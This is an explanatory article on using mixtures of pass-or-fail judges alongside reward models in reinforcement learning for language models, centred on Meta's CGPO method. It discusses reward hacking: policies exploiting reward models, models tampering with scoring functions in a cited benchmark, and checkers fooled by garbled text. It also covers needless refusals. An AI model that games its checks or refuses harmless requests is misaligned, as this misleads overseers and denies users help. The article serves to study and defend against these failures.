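# Mixtures of task-specific judges as constraint filters in reinforcement learning for language models

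## Why a reward model needs judges beside it

A mixture of judges is a set of pass-or-fail checks that developers run on a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. Each check covers one requirement, such as getting a sum right, writing a program that passes its tests, leaving out dangerous content, or not refusing a harmless request. The checks work alongside a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score for quality. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, September 2024) introduced this arrangement at Meta as part of a training method called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO).

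The judges in a mixture of judges are separate programs and models, all outside the model being trained. Despite the similar name, a mixture-of-experts network is a single model with many internal sub-networks, only a few of which run on any given piece of text. The CGPO paper also uses the phrase "multi-expert alignment", which refers to giving each kind of prompt its own judges, reward model and training settings.

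### How preferences become a score

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This distribution is the model's *policy*, written $\pi_w(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ the response and $w$ the model's parameters. A *generation* is one response sampled from the current policy during training. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters to make good generations more likely, so it needs a way to measure how good a generation is.

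Human raters cannot supply the measure as training goes along. The CGPO runs made 600 updates with a batch of 1,024, which comes to more than 600,000 items for a single run. Developers instead collect a stock of comparisons beforehand, in which someone has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as the better, and they fit a reward model $r(s,a)$ to those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

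$$P(a_p \succ a_n \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_p) - r(s,a_n)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $a_p$ to $a_n$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. For the same reason, as Xu and colleagues point out, a score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another may not be comparable.

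With the reward model in place, the training objective is to find the parameters that give the highest expected score over the prompts in the training set $D$:

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_w}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

Most developers penalize the policy for drifting from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They measure the drift with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_w(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Developers subtract $\beta$ times this quantity from the expected reward, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily. They do this because a reward model has learned from a particular sort of response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy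 close to that sort.

### When the wrong answer scores higher

Xu and colleagues show three pairs of responses in which their own reward models scored the worse response higher. The first pair answers a request to simplify $9 \cdot \frac{12}{7} \cdot \frac{-35}{36}$, which equals −15. One response cancels the factors neatly but drops the minus sign and gets 15; it scores 4.75. The other gets −15 and scores 4.59. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.16 means the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the wrong solution is about 54%. That is close to chance, although the question has only one right answer.

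In the second pair, the task is to write a Python function that decides whether a number is a perfect cube. One response checks the input against a long hand-typed list of cubes and scores 1.8. The other computes a root and tests it, and scores 0.96. The gap of 0.84 corresponds to a 70% preference for the list. The paper labels the list low quality and the general program high quality, which is a fair judgement of their methods, but both programs are broken as printed. The list contains a stray word that would stop Python from running the code, and it gives the cube of 13 as 2163 instead of 2197. The general program takes an integer square root instead of a cube root, so it accepts 0, 1 and 8 but rejects 27. Both programs would have failed a few simple unit tests, and human readers also seem to have missed the square root error.

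In the third pair, which concerns safety, a user asks about little-known things that could kill a person instantly. The reward model gives a plain list of examples a score of 0.37 and a reply that opens with cautions a score of −0.44. Choosing the better reply is more a matter of policy than determining the sign of a product, but the ranking is again wrong under the guidelines the researchers were training for.

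Three chosen examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. They are errors of ranking, and they become a problem once training acts on them. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the measured score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking in terms of the gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy that stands in for it. Early in training, a higher proxy score usually goes with a better response. Further optimisation moves the policy towards responses of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, where the score may depend on surface features such as length or a confident tone.

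The KL penalty slows the process down, but it measures only distance from the starting model, not correctness. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. For two responses to the same prompt, this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration, the 0.16 gap from the arithmetic example gives a factor of $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. If the starting model produced the two solutions equally often, the optimal policy would produce the wrong one about five times as often as the right one, even with the penalty. Real training stops short of that optimum and learns from many prompts, so the figure shows the direction of the pressure but does not predict the outcome. Raising $\beta$ would shrink the factor,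 but it would also weaken every correct preference.

### Why adding more reward models does not cure it

A common response is to train several reward models, one for each thing that matters, and to optimise their weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined checkable rewards, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight. The paper notes that someone must tune the weights of any such sum by hand, and that its components may push the policy in conflicting directions.

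The standard example of conflicting rewards is helpfulness and harmlessness. Xu and colleagues note that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well on safe prompts but lead to risky responses on dangerous ones. Suppose each reward runs from 0 to 1 and a user asks how to make a bomb. Full instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal totals only 0.1. Reversing the weights fixes this case but can favor needless refusals. The CGPO test set for such refusals includes the question "How to kill the lights". If the harmlessness model gives a helpful answer 0 because of the word "kill", that answer totals 0.1 and a refusal totals 0.9.

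This trade-off comes from scoring both prompts with the same blend, not from the prompts themselves. A large enough model can refuse the first and answer the second, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle be optimal on both.

Flaws that differ between reward models are even harder to average away. Each model stops tracking quality after a different amount of training, so no single stopping point works for all of them. Reweighting also can't reveal a mistake that no component detects. If a missing minus sign doesn't lower any term in the sum, it won't lower the total under any weights.

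Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, that a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward is sound. They trained models on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. A response that meets only the correctness requirement earns one point, as does one that meets only the format requirement, so the update treats them alike. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so the policy learned them first. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the part for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. This implies that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Most responses were now short, well formatted and wrong, and each group of samples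 contained few correct ones for the update to reinforce.

Training with fixed weights lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, from 86.4% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 26.0% to 6.8% on harder competition problems from the AIME. Yet the plain average of accuracy, format and length over three benchmarks rose from 46 to 75, so anyone watching only that average would have thought the training had succeeded. A weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved on MATH-500 from 21% to 36% under the same weights. Yuan and colleagues also prevented the damage to Qwen by adjusting the weights during training, without any pass-or-fail check, and that version finished at 86.6% on MATH-500. Their results are therefore evidence against fixed weights more than against weighted sums in general.

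Choosing better fixed weights is not straightforward. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write diagrams of business processes. With Qwen2.5, every weighted reward made the diagrams more readable but less compliant with the notation's rules, whichever of the two the weights were meant to favour. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, also show that adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation twice, which changes their effective weights. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.8, their formula turns a chosen 90:10 split into roughly 63:37, measured on versions of the rewards with the overlap removed.

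In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a policy has begun to exploit a multi-part reward, he recommends gating the reward on correctness, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for its other qualities. A judge gates the reward in the same way, on correctness and on other requirements.

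### Judges, constraints and the training loop

A *constraint* is a yes-or-no requirement on a response. For each constraint $h$ there is a set $F_h$ of prompt-response pairs that satisfy it, and the *feasible region* is the overlap of all these sets:

$$F = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_M$$

Because $F$ is an intersection, a response that fails one requirement is outside $F$ however well it meets the others. This excludes the neat wrong answer that earned two points out of three from the weighted sum. CGPO maximizes expected reward over policies whose responses stay in $F$ and whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays under a set limit.

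A *judge* is a program or language model that returns a verdict on one constraint, 1 for pass or 0 for fail. The verdict can be wrong. The pairs that the judges pass make up the *judged-feasible region*, and training has access only to this region, not to the set of pairs that truly satisfy the constraints. CGPO's mathematics judge, for example, compares the answer in the final sentence of a response with a stored solution. A correct answer in the wrong format fails, which is a false rejection. A muddled derivation that ends on the right number passes, which is a false acceptance if the constraint was sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that programs that check outcomes are also imperfect proxies in general, because they reward the final answer and ignore how the model reached it.

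There is some evidence that models exploit such gaps, so judges reduce the room for error but can be exploited themselves. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that scored the work. DeepSeek-V3 took the shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, its sibling with further reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this comparison suggestive.

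Each turn of the CGPO loop begins with a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates several responses to each. Suppose the prompt is the earlier arithmetic problem and the policy produces four responses: two end in −15, one ends in 15, and one stops without an answer. The judge compares each with the stored solution and passes the first two, which go into a positive group. The other two go into a negative group. When several judges apply, a response that fails any of them goes into the negative group. The reward model also scores every response. The wrong solution may still get 4.75, the highest score of the four, but because it is in the negative group, that score can no longer lead training to favour it. One of CGPO's three optimisers then updates the policy to make high-scoring passing responses more likely, and two of the three also make failing responses less likely. The updated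 policy generates the responses for the next turn.

The reward model learned from comparisons collected before reinforcement learning began, while the judges examine the policy's current responses. A judge that compares the final answer with a known correct answer, such as −15, works equally well on a response unlike anything in the old data. A language model used as a judge is not guaranteed to, because it also learned from a particular range of text.

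The judges alone do not settle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so CGPO also sorts prompts into separate *tasks*, each with its own reward model, judges and optimiser settings. The bomb question goes to a harmful-intent task, which has a safety reward model and a safety judge. The question about the lights goes to general chat, which has a helpfulness reward model and a judge for needless refusals. CGPO scores neither prompt with a 90:10 blend, provided the sorting is right, and a language model may do that sorting using definitions of the categories.

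CGPO uses weights only to combine the parameter changes proposed by each task, which it adds together using task weights that the developers fix in advance. These weights set how much each task counts in the shared update and do not affect how two responses to the same prompt are ranked. Xu and colleagues leave choosing the weights automatically to future work.

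## Choosing the constraints and building the judges

To set up a mixture of judges, a developer sorts the prompts into tasks, lists the mistakes each task's reward model tends to make, and looks for a check that would catch each one. Xu and colleagues chose the CGPO judges in roughly this way, matching them to the weaknesses of each reward model and to the standards they had set for the trained model. For instance, their reward model often failed to tell true claims from false ones, so they added a factuality judge for general chat.

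Public tests of reward models can supply part of the list. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores a reward model separately on skills such as spotting factual errors, enforcing exact instructions like "Answer without the letter u", and mathematics up to college level. A low score on one skill suggests building a judge for it. *RM-Bench* (2024) divides its safety test into harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and harmful prompts. The reward model should prefer the informative reply for the first group and the refusal for the second. A reward model that is too cautious does badly on the first group and well on the second. A single safety score wouldn't show the developer whether to build a judge against refusals or one against dangerous content.

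These tests use responses from other models and leave out some difficult cases. *RewardBench 2*, for example, labels a response as accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agree on the label. A developer therefore also needs to read high-scoring responses from their own policy, because the reward model's mistakes on those responses will harm training.

A known failure can become a constraint only if the judge has something to check the response against. Many CGPO prompts come with metadata the judge can use, such as the correct answer, unit tests or format rules. A judge can't be used on prompts that lack the metadata it needs.

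The table gives CGPO's five tasks and three reward models, with the judges that the paper's text describes for each task.

| Task | Prompts used in training | Reward model | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | UltraChat and LMSys-55k (conversations), XSTest (tests of needless refusal), TriviaQA and ARC (trivia and school science) | Helpfulness | False refusal; factuality, on TriviaQA and ARC only |
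| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with format rules | Helpfulness | Precise instruction following |
| Mathematics and code | MATH, GSM8K and AQuA (mathematics), APPS (programming) | Helpfulness | Final-answer check for mathematics; unit tests for code |
| Engagement intent | LMSys-1M (conversations) | Engagement | None described |
| Harmful intent | Prompts from the safety reward model's training set | Safety | Safety |

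Xu and colleagues used one helpfulness reward model for three tasks because they found that the tasks were positively correlated and expected a model trained on all three to do better than three separate models. Each task still needs different judges because the reward model fails differently on an arithmetic problem than on a trivia question. The engagement reward model predicts whether a user would click "like". Users may well like a flattering or wrong answer, but the paper describes no judge for this task.

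The paper's overview table has some entries that the text doesn't explain. It marks the false refusal judge for two tasks, but the text discusses it only for general chat. It also marks a "style" judge for two tasks, but the paper never describes what style it enforces or whether it is a program or a language model. The conclusion refers to seven constraints, while the section on judges describes five. The researchers probably reached seven by counting mathematics and code separately and adding style. Anyone reproducing CGPO would have to guess at the style judge or leave it out, and a style rule could plausibly affect scores on chat benchmarks.

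### Judges that run as programs

Programs are the natural choice where a fixed procedure can settle the question. CGPO uses them for mathematics, code and format instructions.

Every mathematics prompt includes an instruction to end with the words "The final answer is" and then the answer, which makes it easy for the judge to extract the answer from the final sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the model must find the average of the two solutions of $ax^2 - 2ax + b = 0$. The solutions always add up to 2, so the average is 1, and the answer stored in the metadata is "1". A response that ends with "The final answer is 1" passes, but one that reaches 1 and then adds a closing remark may fail because the answer is no longer in the final sentence.

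Xu and colleagues accept false rejections of this kind, arguing that failing a badly formatted answer also teaches the policy to follow instructions. This is reasonable when the prompt specifies the format. The argument is weaker when a response follows the format but writes the right answer differently, such as 0.5 where the stored answer is 1/2. That response breaks no instruction, so failing it would only teach the policy to guess which form the dataset uses. Xu and colleagues don't specify which equivalent forms their comparison accepts.

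The coding judge finds the block of code in the response, runs it on every unit test in the metadata, and passes the response only if the code passes every test. One example prompt asks for a function that finds the "similar elements" of two tuples, which are ordered lists in Python. It comes with three tests:

- (3, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 7, 4, 10) should give (4, 5)
- (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 4, 3, 7) should give (3, 4)
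- (11, 12, 14, 13) and (17, 15, 14, 13) should give (13, 14)

Suppose a program returns the shared elements in the order they appear in the first tuple. It passes the first two tests, but on the last it returns (14, 13) and fails. The prompt didn't require sorted output, so this is a false rejection, caused by the tests rather than the judge's code. The tests can also cause false acceptances. None of them contains a repeated number, so a program that mishandles repeats would still pass. The tests limit how accurate a coding judge can be, so a developer who wants to improve the judge will mostly be improving its tests.

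For instruction following, the judge reads a list of rules from the metadata and checks the response against each with string-matching code. If the prompt asks for an answer in English capitals, the metadata contains the entry "english_capital", and the judge checks for lower-case letters. Only the reward model assesses the quality of the answer. The paper gives the number of rule types as over 30 in one place and as 23 in another, where it lists them. They include word counts, forbidden words, a required title, no commas, and valid JSON (a structured data format).

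Xu and colleagues generated these prompts automatically. They picked a topic and up to three rules at random, had Llama 3 70B write a prompt that combined them, and repeated this 30,000 times. A large and a small Llama model then answered each prompt. The researchers kept a prompt only if one response followed the rules and the other broke them, which left 11,668, or about 39%. This removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for both models.

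The judge relies on the stored rule, which may not match the prompt. In one of the worked examples included in the instructions to Llama, the rule requires at least 40 sentences, but the prompt written for it asks for at least 5. If Llama made similar mistakes, the judge would fail a ten-sentence answer that followed the prompt. The filtering step would have removed many such prompts, because both models would probably have failed them, but it would not have removed a prompt for which one model happened to write 40 sentences.

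### Judges that are language models

CGPO uses language models to judge whether a reply is dangerous or refuses a request, because no short program can decide these questions.

The developer writes a template with slots for the response and any other material the judge needs, and picks one word to stand for a pass and another to stand for a fail. The judge model processes the filled-in template. Like any language model, it then assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. CGPO doesn't let the judge write an answer. It looks up the probabilities of the two chosen tokens and takes the larger:

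$$J(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{pass token}) > p(\text{fail token}) \\ 0 & \text{if } p(\text{pass token}) < p(\text{fail token}) \end{cases}$$

Suppose the pass token has a probability of 0.45, the fail token 0.35, and all other tokens combined 0.20. The response passes every time. If the developer sampled a token instead, the same response would fail 35% of the time and get no usable verdict 20% of the time.

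The comparison ignores how confident the judge is. A response with a pass probability of 0.45 and a fail probability of 0.35 passes, and so does one with 0.98 and 0.01. A developer who worries more about false acceptances could divide the pass probability by the sum of the two and set a higher threshold. The first response scores $0.45 / 0.80 = 0.56$, which is above CGPO's implicit threshold of one half but would fail a threshold of 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

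Two details could confuse someone rebuilding these judges from the published templates. The answer options in the factuality template are "TRUE or FALSE", but the paper lists the tokens as "True" and "False", and a model may give the two spellings quite different probabilities. The main text also describes these judges as giving reasons for their verdicts, but a judge can't do so if its probabilities are read straight after the template.

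**Safety.** The safety judge is LlamaGuard2, a classifier that Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. Its prompt template includes a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, with an instruction to assess only the last turn. The model should answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, list the categories on a second line. CGPO needs only the first word. Xu and colleagues added this judge because their safety reward model wasn't accurate enough by itself. That reward model also comes from Llama 3 8B, so the two may share some weaknesses.

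**Factuality.** The factuality judge is Llama 3 70B with no extra training. It is given the question, the stored answer and the response in a template, and decides whether the response contains the factual information in the stored answer. The paper's main text describes a different check, in which the judge decides whether claims in the response contradict verified facts. The table shows both checks on one of the paper's example questions, "Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published?", with the stored answer "Harry S. Truman". The responses are invented, and the verdicts assume that the judge applies each wording literally.

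| Response | Contains the stored answer? | Avoids contradicting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harry S. Truman. | Pass | Pass |
| Dwight Eisenhower. | Fail | Fail |
| I don't know. | Fail | Pass |
| Harry S. Truman, who took office in 1948. | Pass | Pass |

The two checks differ on "I don't know". Under the template's wording, admitting ignorance always fails and a guess sometimes passes, so the judge encourages the policy to guess, even though it is meant to reduce made-up claims. The last response is false, since Truman took office in 1945, but neither check catches it because the stored answer is only a name. To catch it, the judge would need a template that asked about every claim, plus either a fuller reference or its own knowledge of the subject.

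**False refusal.** Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a judge on responses labelled "True" if they refused and "False" if they did not. During policy training, the judge receives the policy's response without the user's prompt, so it can detect refusals but can't distinguish needless ones from justified ones. For example, "I can't help with that" gets the same verdict whether the user asked how to kill the lights or how to build a bomb.

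A judge that fails refusals can still do its job if every prompt it covers deserves an answer, which depends on how well the developer has sorted the prompts. If a request for bomb instructions ends up in general chat, the judge will fail a refusal and pass a response that gives the instructions. XSTest is one possible source of such prompts. *RM-Bench* describes it as having one set of prompts that a model should answer and another that it should refuse. The CGPO paper lists 2,700 XSTest prompts under general chat and doesn't mention removing the ones that a model should refuse.

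The obvious remedy is to include the prompt in the template. *RM-OPD* (2026) has an example of suitable wording. Its safety instructions tell the judge to decide first what the request really needs, and to count a response as a failure if it refuses a harmless request that merely sounds frightening. They also warn that a response can open with a refusal and then supply harmful methods. The instructions are for choosing between responses, so a developer would have to adapt them to give a pass or a fail. The adapted judge would also have a harder task than spotting a refusal and might make more mistakes.

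### Measuring the two kinds of error

Reading a template can reveal what a judge is likely to get wrong, but not how often. The CGPO paper reports no error rates for its judges. To estimate them, a developer needs human labels for a sample of the policy's responses.

The developer randomly samples the current policy's responses to prompts that the judge covers. People then label each response as satisfying or violating the constraint, without seeing the judge's verdict. They should apply the constraint the developer cares about, which may differ from the question in the judge's template. For example, labellers checking the factuality judge should decide whether everything in the response is true, so that they count the judge's approval of the false claim about 1948 as a false acceptance. If they only checked whether the response contains the stored fact, as the template asks, they would pass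 the response too, and the judge would look perfect.

Here is an invented sample of 200 responses:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraint | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Violates the constraint | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of responses that satisfy the constraint but that the judge rejects, here 15 out of 150, or 10%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of responses that violate the constraint but that the judge accepts, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Overall accuracy is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%, but this figure can mislead, because a judge that accepted every response would filter out nothing and still be 75% accurate (150 out of 200).

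Many papers report precision and recall instead. *Recall* is the share of satisfying responses that pass, which equals one minus the false rejection rate. In this sample it is 90%. *Precision* is the share of passing responses that satisfy the constraint, here 135 out of 145, or 93%.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the policy's responses satisfy the constraint. Suppose the prompts become much harder, so that only 20 of 200 responses satisfy it. With the same error rates, the judge passes 18 of those 20 and 36 of the 180 violations. Precision falls from 93% to 33%, so two thirds of the responses in the positive group now violate the constraint.

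If a judge accepts 10 of 50 violations, the 95% confidence interval for its false-acceptance rate is roughly 11% to 33%, which is too wide to tell a fairly good judge from a poor one. To narrow it, the developer has to find and label more violations, because responses that satisfy the constraint don't count toward this rate.

Measured error rates for the judges would also help the developer set the optimiser. Xu and colleagues use a looser limit on KL divergence and more generations per prompt for mathematics, code and instruction following, on the grounds that these tasks have precise judges. They use a tighter limit and fewer generations for general chat. Without measured error rates, the developer has to assume which judges are precise enough for the looser settings.

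### How accurate are judges in practice?

The most detailed measurements here concern mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets and collected two responses to each question, giving 8,000 responses. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the known answer. The researchers compared 1,000 of the labels with human judgements and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

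Three popular rule-based checkers each had precision above 99% when tested on responses from a strong open model, so an answer that passed was almost certainly right. But their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Recall fell as low as 78% on Skywork-OR1, a more difficult set, and one checker's recall was only 47% on a set of general science questions. Such checkers have trouble with equivalent answers written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or $0.5\pi$ and 90° in a geometry problem.

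Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the checkers misjudge. They compared different models, but something similar could happen within a single training run. As the policy improves, it may solve problems whose answers the judge can't recognise as correct, and training would then penalise it for solving them.

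The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how reading through a small sample of problems and solutions by hand led the team to drop two of the available checkers. The team used another, Math-Verify, extensively, but warns that it can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Parsing can also change the mathematical expression in the stored answer, which a developer would miss by testing only how the judge handles responses.

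Huang and colleagues then used a language model to re-examine only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. About one in six of the rejected answers in their test was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model not specially trained for this task, recovered 59% of these, and 79% of the answers it passed were correct. The best specially trained model recovered 86%, with a precision of 90%. The combined system's recall was about 3 points higher than the rule-based checker's, and its precision stayed above 98%.

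They also used the combination in training. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a run with the rule-based checker alone reached an average of 55.0 over six mathematics benchmarks. With an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model added as the second checker, the average was 57.3. Each figure comes from its run's best checkpoint, so both may be somewhat too high, but the gap suggests that false rejections had been limiting the policy's performance.

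*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the program Math-Verify with 13 model-based checkers on 168 cases and also trains models with each kind of checker. A strong model-based checker mattered much more when the answers were difficult to verify, so a program alone may be enough for a dataset of plain numbers.

A more accurate judge doesn't always lead to better training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers, which raised its precision on rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker peaked at 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original.

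The researchers found that model-based checkers were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy learned to write things that the checker wrongly accepted. Fine-tuning tended to make this worse. When they tested the checkers directly, empty characters and garbled text fooled every one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that gave only a verdict were more resistant, and a training run with one of them showed no reward hacking.

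CGPO's language-model judges also give a verdict without written reasoning, which may be an advantage. But the more robust checkers only compared a mathematical answer with a reference, and the result may not apply to judging safety or refusals. The failure of the fine-tuned checker is a good reason to keep sampling from the current policy. A sample collected before training can't include exploits the policy hasn't found yet, so the measured false acceptance rate will be too low once the policy begins to exploit the judge.

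Judges of open-ended instructions appear to be less accurate. In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write increasingly difficult instructions and another to follow them. A frozen copy of the second model judged the responses, giving a separate verdict on each constraint. Over three rounds of training, it agreed with human labels 73% to 74% of the time. Another copy, which filtered out contradictory or invalid instructions, agreed 79% to 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues consider the judge's figure reasonable because people can disagree about whether a response meets a vague requirement.

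The main results don't divide these errors into false acceptances and false rejections. If half of 100 responses satisfied their constraints and the judge made 26 mistakes, it could have passed 26 of the 50 violations, failed 26 of the 50 good responses, or done some of each. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.72, but F1 combines precision and recall into one number and counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it doesn't show which kind is more common. A developer would need that breakdown to decide whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient.

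The SEIF judge was nonetheless good enough to train with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.9 to 78.6 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, so the gain doesn't rest on the judge's verdicts. Keeping the judge and the filter fixed, instead of copying them from the latest model, lowered the final score by 1.8 points. But SEIF's reward is the share of constraints the judge marks as satisfied, so on an instruction with five constraints, a single wrong verdict changes the reward by only a fifth. In CGPO, one wrong "fail" moves a good response into the negative group, so a judge with the same accuracy could do considerably more harm there.

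## What to do when judges disagree

A policy asked who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared might answer "Dwight Eisenhower". The judge for needless refusals passes this answer because it isn't a refusal, but the judge for factual accuracy fails it because the right answer is Truman. Both verdicts are correct, so the developer only has to decide whether one failure is enough to reject the response.

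Borderline requests are harder to handle. When a request is partly dangerous, a full answer may fail the safety judge, while a refusal fails the judge that checks for needless refusals. Both verdicts may again be correct, but the two constraints are hard to meet together, and the policy may not produce any response that does so.

Sometimes two judges check the same constraint. If one mathematics checker accepts an answer and another rejects it, one of them is wrong, and the developer needs a way to guess which.

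### One failure is enough

Xu and colleagues reject a response if it fails any one of its task's judges, since the feasible region is an intersection. The combined verdict $y$ is therefore the product of the separate verdicts:

$$y = J_1 \wedge J_2 \wedge \dots \wedge J_M = \prod_{h=1}^{M} J_h(s,a)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", but line 5 of the paper's Algorithm 1, which sets out the training loop for a single task, has $\vee$, which means "or". This is an error, since the text requires "and". As printed, the line would accept a response that passed only one judge. "Or" would be correct if 1 marked a violation, but line 7 puts responses with $y = 1$ in the positive group, so the violations would then become the examples to imitate.

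A programmer who copied the line would get no error message. Mathematics and code would train normally, because the two symbols give the same result when a prompt has only one judge. But trivia questions have both a factuality judge and a false refusal judge. A response to one would go into the negative group only if it was a refusal and also lacked the right answer, so the wrong answer "Dwight Eisenhower" would count as a positive example.

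TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face, includes a ready-made version of the rule. The library's documentation page *Judges* describes AllTrueJudge, which returns 1 only if every judge inside it returns 1, and returns 0 if any judge returns 0. A judge can also return −1 if its call fails, for instance because the judge model gave an invalid answer, and AllTrueJudge then returns −1 too. According to the documentation, the judges are experimental and may change.

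These descriptions leave unclear what happens when one judge returns 0 and another returns −1. The library's source code checks for −1 first, so the combined result is −1. This discards a useful verdict, because a response that fails one working judge would be rejected whatever the broken judge had returned. A developer could keep those verdicts by checking for 0 first.

If each of seven judges independently fails on 1% of calls, about 7% of responses have at least one failed call. Hugging Face leaves the calling program to handle these failures. Counting them as passes would let unchecked responses into the positive group, and counting them as fails would penalise the policy because a server timed out. A better approach is to retry the call and leave the response out of the update if the retry fails. This could still distort training if the failures follow a pattern. If long responses exceed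 the judge's input limit, for example, the policy would never learn from them.

### How false rejections add up

Under the one-failure rule, a good response survives only if every judge accepts it. If each of $M$ judges rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of good responses, and their errors are independent, the share that survives is $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. The table also gives the chance that a prompt with four good responses loses all of them.

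| Number of judges | False rejection rate of each | Good responses that pass | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 5% | 70% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 64% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 20% | 21% | 39% |

Seven judges can therefore jointly reject most of the policy's good responses, even if each judge's error rate would be tolerable alone. For 90% of good responses to pass all seven, each judge could wrongly reject only about 1.5% of them.

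CGPO assigns different judges to different tasks, and no prompt gets more than two of the judges described in the paper's text. The top and third rows are therefore closer to CGPO's situation than the rows for seven judges, which would apply if a developer put every judge on every prompt as a precaution.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the effect depends on what they have in common. If all seven judges misjudged responses with the same unusual formatting, they would reject many of the same responses, and fewer good responses would be lost overall. If all seven wrongly rejected the same 20% of good responses, 80% would pass, compared with 21% if their errors were independent.

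Errors that recur across responses to the same prompt do more harm than independent errors. In the earlier coding example, the unit tests required sorted output although the prompt didn't ask for it, so several correct programs could fail for the same reason. If the verdict on a good response in the last row of the table depended entirely on the prompt, 21% of good responses would still pass, but the chance of losing all four would rise from 39% to 79%. Most prompts would then give the policy no passing response to learn from.

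A judge for one constraint adds little protection against violations of another. Suppose a response breaks only the factuality constraint, and the factuality judge misses 20% of such responses. Adding six judges for other constraints, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of responses, would reduce the share that gets through to about 15%. But those six judges would reject false responses only by accident, and they would reject true responses just as often.

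### Constraints that are hard to meet together

Going by the paper's text, CGPO never applies both the safety judge and the false refusal judge to the same prompt, because it sorts prompts into tasks. Suppose a user makes a borderline request, asking which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. If the prompt goes to the harmful-intent task, a refusal passes the safety judge and no other judge rejects it. If it goes to general chat, a refusal fails the false refusal judge, and no safety judge checks how much detail an answer gives. How the prompt is sorted therefore largely determines how the policy learns to respond.

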